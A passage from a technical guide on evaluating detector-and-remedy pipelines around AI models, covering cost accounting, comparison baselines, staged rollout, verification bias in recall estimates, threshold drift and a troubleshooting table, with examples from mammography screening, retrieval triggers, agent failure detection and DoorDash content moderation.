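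The cost row should cover every stage, including the people who work at the end of the pipeline. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies of AI in mammography. Replacing one of two radiologists with AI halved the first readings, but in two large simulations it raised the number of disagreements to settle by 270% and 305%. In the second, the share of examinations with a disagreement rose from about 5% to 20%. If settling each one takes a single extra reading, radiologists would do about 120 readings per 100 examinations instead of 205, but those who settle disagreements would have four times as much work.

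For a task that either succeeds or fails, the table shrinks to four counts, and Vasudev and colleagues summarise them in one formula. If p is the share of tasks that fail without help, r the share of those that the remedy rescues, and d the share of successful tasks that it ruins, the success rate changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d

The remedy helps only when p is above d/(r + d), the same rule as for searches. Vasudev and colleagues estimated these rates from a pilot of 50 simulated household tasks. The agent failed 89% of the time (p), and the remedy rescued 12% of the failures (r) and ruined 56% of the successes (d). The failure rate was above the resulting threshold of 82%, so the formula predicted a small gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version of the remedy raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

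A pilot this small can easily mislead, though. If each task ran three times, the published rates are consistent with about 16 rescued runs and 9 ruined ones. A remedy with no net effect would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time.

### Baselines that a routing design has to beat

Comparing the pipeline with a baseline of **never acting** shows whether it helps at all. In the HotpotQA tests, the agent Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 57% of questions without intervention. With the detector in use, it succeeded on 51% at the standard threshold and 54% at the best one, so the operator should have switched the remedy off.

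**Always acting**, which means applying the remedy to everything, shows whether the detector is worth having. If it gives better answers, the detector is useful only for saving time or money. In *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* (2025), searching every time gave an F1 score of 0.552. Two triggers based on the model's uncertainty scored 0.535 and 0.524 with a little over half as many searches. An operator who pays for each search might accept the lower scores, but one with a free internal search engine probably wouldn't.

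**Applying the remedy to a random sample of the same size** shows whether the detector chooses the right items. Without this baseline, a good remedy can make a useless detector look effective. Vasudev and colleagues undid random steps as often as their detector would have, and the agent succeeded on 49% of questions, compared with 51% when the detector chose the steps. With only 100 questions, that gap could easily be due to chance. A crude rule that allowed interventions only after the fifth step did about as well as the detector, at 53%.

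When a system applies the remedy at most once per item, the operator can calculate the random baseline from the other two. Moskvoretskii and colleagues didn't test one, but their figures are enough to work it out. On TriviaQA, where constant searching lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 61.0%, searching for a random 22% of questions should give

63.6 − 0.22 × 2.6 = 63.0%

The entropy trigger scored 65.0% with the same number of searches, so choosing which questions to search for added about 2 points. The same calculation gives a gain of 2.3 points on Natural Questions and only 0.5 on HotpotQA, where the trigger led to a search for nearly every question. This shortcut doesn't work for agents, because an early intervention changes all the later steps.

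Simulating a perfect detector also gives an upper limit on what a better detector could achieve with the same remedy. Vasudev and colleagues intervened only in runs they already knew would fail, and Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 57% to 64.7%. Running each task twice and always keeping the better attempt would have given 68%. When a better detector could add so little, the operator should improve or replace the remedy.

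### The order of a rollout

The first test should use labelled data from a different source than the data used to train the detector and set its thresholds. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on ordinary traffic from one Google product and tested them on traffic from another. They also chose thresholds using only prompts unrelated to coding, then measured false flags only on coding prompts. A threshold that still works on data from a new source is more likely to work for real users.

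The next step is a shadow deployment, which records the system's decisions without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues ran one for a month. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes another at the food-delivery company DoorDash, for images that customers and couriers exchange. For two weeks, DoorDash sent every image through an outside company's detector, and staff checked the flagged images and a sample of the others. The detector produced too many false positives, so DoorDash chose a different model.

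A shadow deployment of the detector alone can't show whether the remedy works. For a search, the operator can run the remedy in the background too, save the rewritten answer and have people compare it with the one the user got. This comparison isn't possible for most agents, because their actions change what happens next.

The third stage is a test on a small share of live traffic. The most efficient design randomises only the flagged items, because the remedy doesn't affect the others. Suppose the detector flags 2% of answers and the remedy raises the share of flagged answers that are right from 50% to 60%. Detecting this reliably takes about 390 flagged answers in each group. Across all traffic, the same improvement is only 0.2 percentage points, and if 10% of all answers are wrong, detecting it would take about 350,000 answers in each group.

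The operator should assign each account to one group, so that a user can't retry a request until it lands in the other group. For dangerous requests, the operator can compare two remedies, such as refusal and fallback, because leaving half of the flagged requests without a remedy would be reckless.

People can also review the detector's flags at first, before the system acts on them automatically. When DoorDash began monitoring voice calls, staff reviewed the flagged ones and adjusted the thresholds. The system started ending calls by itself only after the results were reliable.

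Live metrics should measure the harm the pipeline is meant to prevent. QCon AI's *After It Works*, which describes DoorDash's later moderation platform, recommends tying metrics to incidents instead of model accuracy. DoorDash reports that verbal-abuse incidents fell by about half after it introduced its system. This is more informative than an AUROC, but there was no control group, so other changes at the company may explain part of the drop.

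The last stage, regular audits of unflagged items, continues for as long as the system runs.

### Errors that nobody looks for

Operators usually check the items a detector flags, because someone has to deal with them anyway. Bad items that the detector misses go unrecorded, so recall looks higher than it is. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this problem through machine learning, where researchers call it selective labels, and medical research, where they call it verification bias.

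*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 invented patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among patients with a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. If the same rates hold for patients without a biopsy, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have the disease, so the actual recall is about 67 out of 117, or 57%.

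Real evaluations have this gap too. Six of the 13 mammography studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed counted only cancers found at screening. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* tested software that screens diabetic patients for eye disease. The software caught all 25 known cases that needed a referral, but 15 of the patients it cleared never had the full examination. If three of those 15 needed a referral, recall would be 89% instead of 100%, and if all 15 did, it would be 62.5%.

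DoorDash found such a gap in its content moderation through complaints. Pereira's later conference talk, also titled *SafeChat*, explains that the fast first-stage model cleared abusive messages written in abbreviations. The second-stage language model might have interpreted them correctly, but it never received them. After safety staff passed on cases, engineers retrained the first stage on abbreviated messages.

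Complaints are a biased sample too. DoorDash's first training examples of unsafe messages came from reported incidents, and people rarely report mild abuse. The model therefore learned from very bad messages and harmless ones, with little in between, and it gave almost every message a very high or very low score.

A random audit of unflagged items corrects the recall estimate, but a small audit gives a very rough answer. In the table's example, 30 of the 840 unflagged claims are false, and the true recall is 70%. An audit of 100 unflagged claims would usually find between one and seven false ones, giving an estimated recall from 89% down to 54%. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their example, where changing a single patient's result moved the corrected recall from 77% to 87%.

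Sampling more heavily just below the threshold finds more errors for the same effort, but the operator has to weight the results to match. If the audit covers one in ten items in that range and one in 100 elsewhere, an error in that range counts as 10 and an error elsewhere counts as 100. The audit still has to include items with the lowest scores, because DoorDash's first stage rated the abbreviated messages safe with high confidence.

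Random audits can't measure recall when bad items are very rare. If 1,000 unflagged requests contain no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 cases per million. Sending known attacks through the system helps, but it only measures how well the system catches attacks someone has already thought of.

### When the operating point moves

A detector's false positive rate and recall can change even when its threshold stays the same, for example because users start sending different kinds of input. At a single threshold, one of Kramár and colleagues' probe designs flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of very long harmless ones. If a product using that probe began accepting whole codebases, it would suddenly flag most of the users who submitted them. Their basic attention probe missed most attacks in long prompts, and an operator would see no surge in flags to warn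 them of that.

Changing the model also changes the operating point. Vasudev and colleagues used one detector on three agents and had to rescale its scores separately for each. They then intervened when the rescaled score predicted a 60% chance of failure, which works out to a raw score of about 0.72 for Qwen-3-8B, 0.97 for GLM-4.7 and 0.60 for MiniMax-M2.1. An operator who switched from Qwen to GLM and kept the old raw threshold would intervene far more often than intended.

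A probe is more vulnerable to this than a detector that reads text, because a new model version may encode the same information differently in its activations. The change isn't always large. Prasad and colleagues' grading probes worked equally well on the original model and on the version they had trained further. But an operator who gets the model from another company may not know when it changed or by how much.

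The share of items that the detector flags is easy to track, but it can stay the same while precision falls. In the table's example, the detector flags 16% of claims. If a new model makes half as many false claims and the false positive rate rises from 10% to 13.2%, the detector still flags 16%, but precision falls from 44% to 22%. Only labels on recent items would reveal the change.

The operator should therefore keep a fixed, labelled set of prompts and run it through the pipeline whenever the model, the system prompt or the detector changes. Each time, the model has to generate new answers and people have to label them, since the old labels apply only to the old text. DoorDash's teams test changes on about 1,000 examples. Pereira says that with larger sets, reviewers stopped paying attention and the labels got worse. The fixed set can reveal changes in the system, but detecting changes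 in what users send takes fresh samples of live traffic.

### Signs that a pipeline is failing

| Sign | What it probably points to | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Flags jump on the day of a release | The new version has shifted the scores | Rerun the fixed prompts and reset the threshold |
| Flags jump for one product or group of users | Their inputs are longer or differ in subject from the test data | Measure false positives for that group separately |
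| Flags drop to almost zero | A broken connection, a wrong setting or a shifted score | Send known bad cases through the live system |
| The number of flags is steady but fewer are correct | Bad items have become rarer, or false positives more common | Label recent flagged and unflagged items |
| Complaints rise while measured recall stays high | Recall counts only the items that someone checked | Audit a random sample of unflagged items |
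| Missed cases resemble each other | The first stage has a blind spot | Add examples of that kind and retrain the first stage |
| The second stage confirms nearly every flag | The first threshold may be too strict, or both stages may share the same errors | Lower the threshold in a shadow test and have people check a sample |
| The reviewers' queue keeps growing | Earlier stages have moved work to people instead of removing it | Count the hours spent at every stage |
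| The detector tests well but final answers don't improve | The remedy does as much damage as good, or the model ignores its results | Fill in the outcome table |
| Random selection gives equally good answers | The detector doesn't find the items that the remedy can help | Try another signal, or act on everything or nothing |
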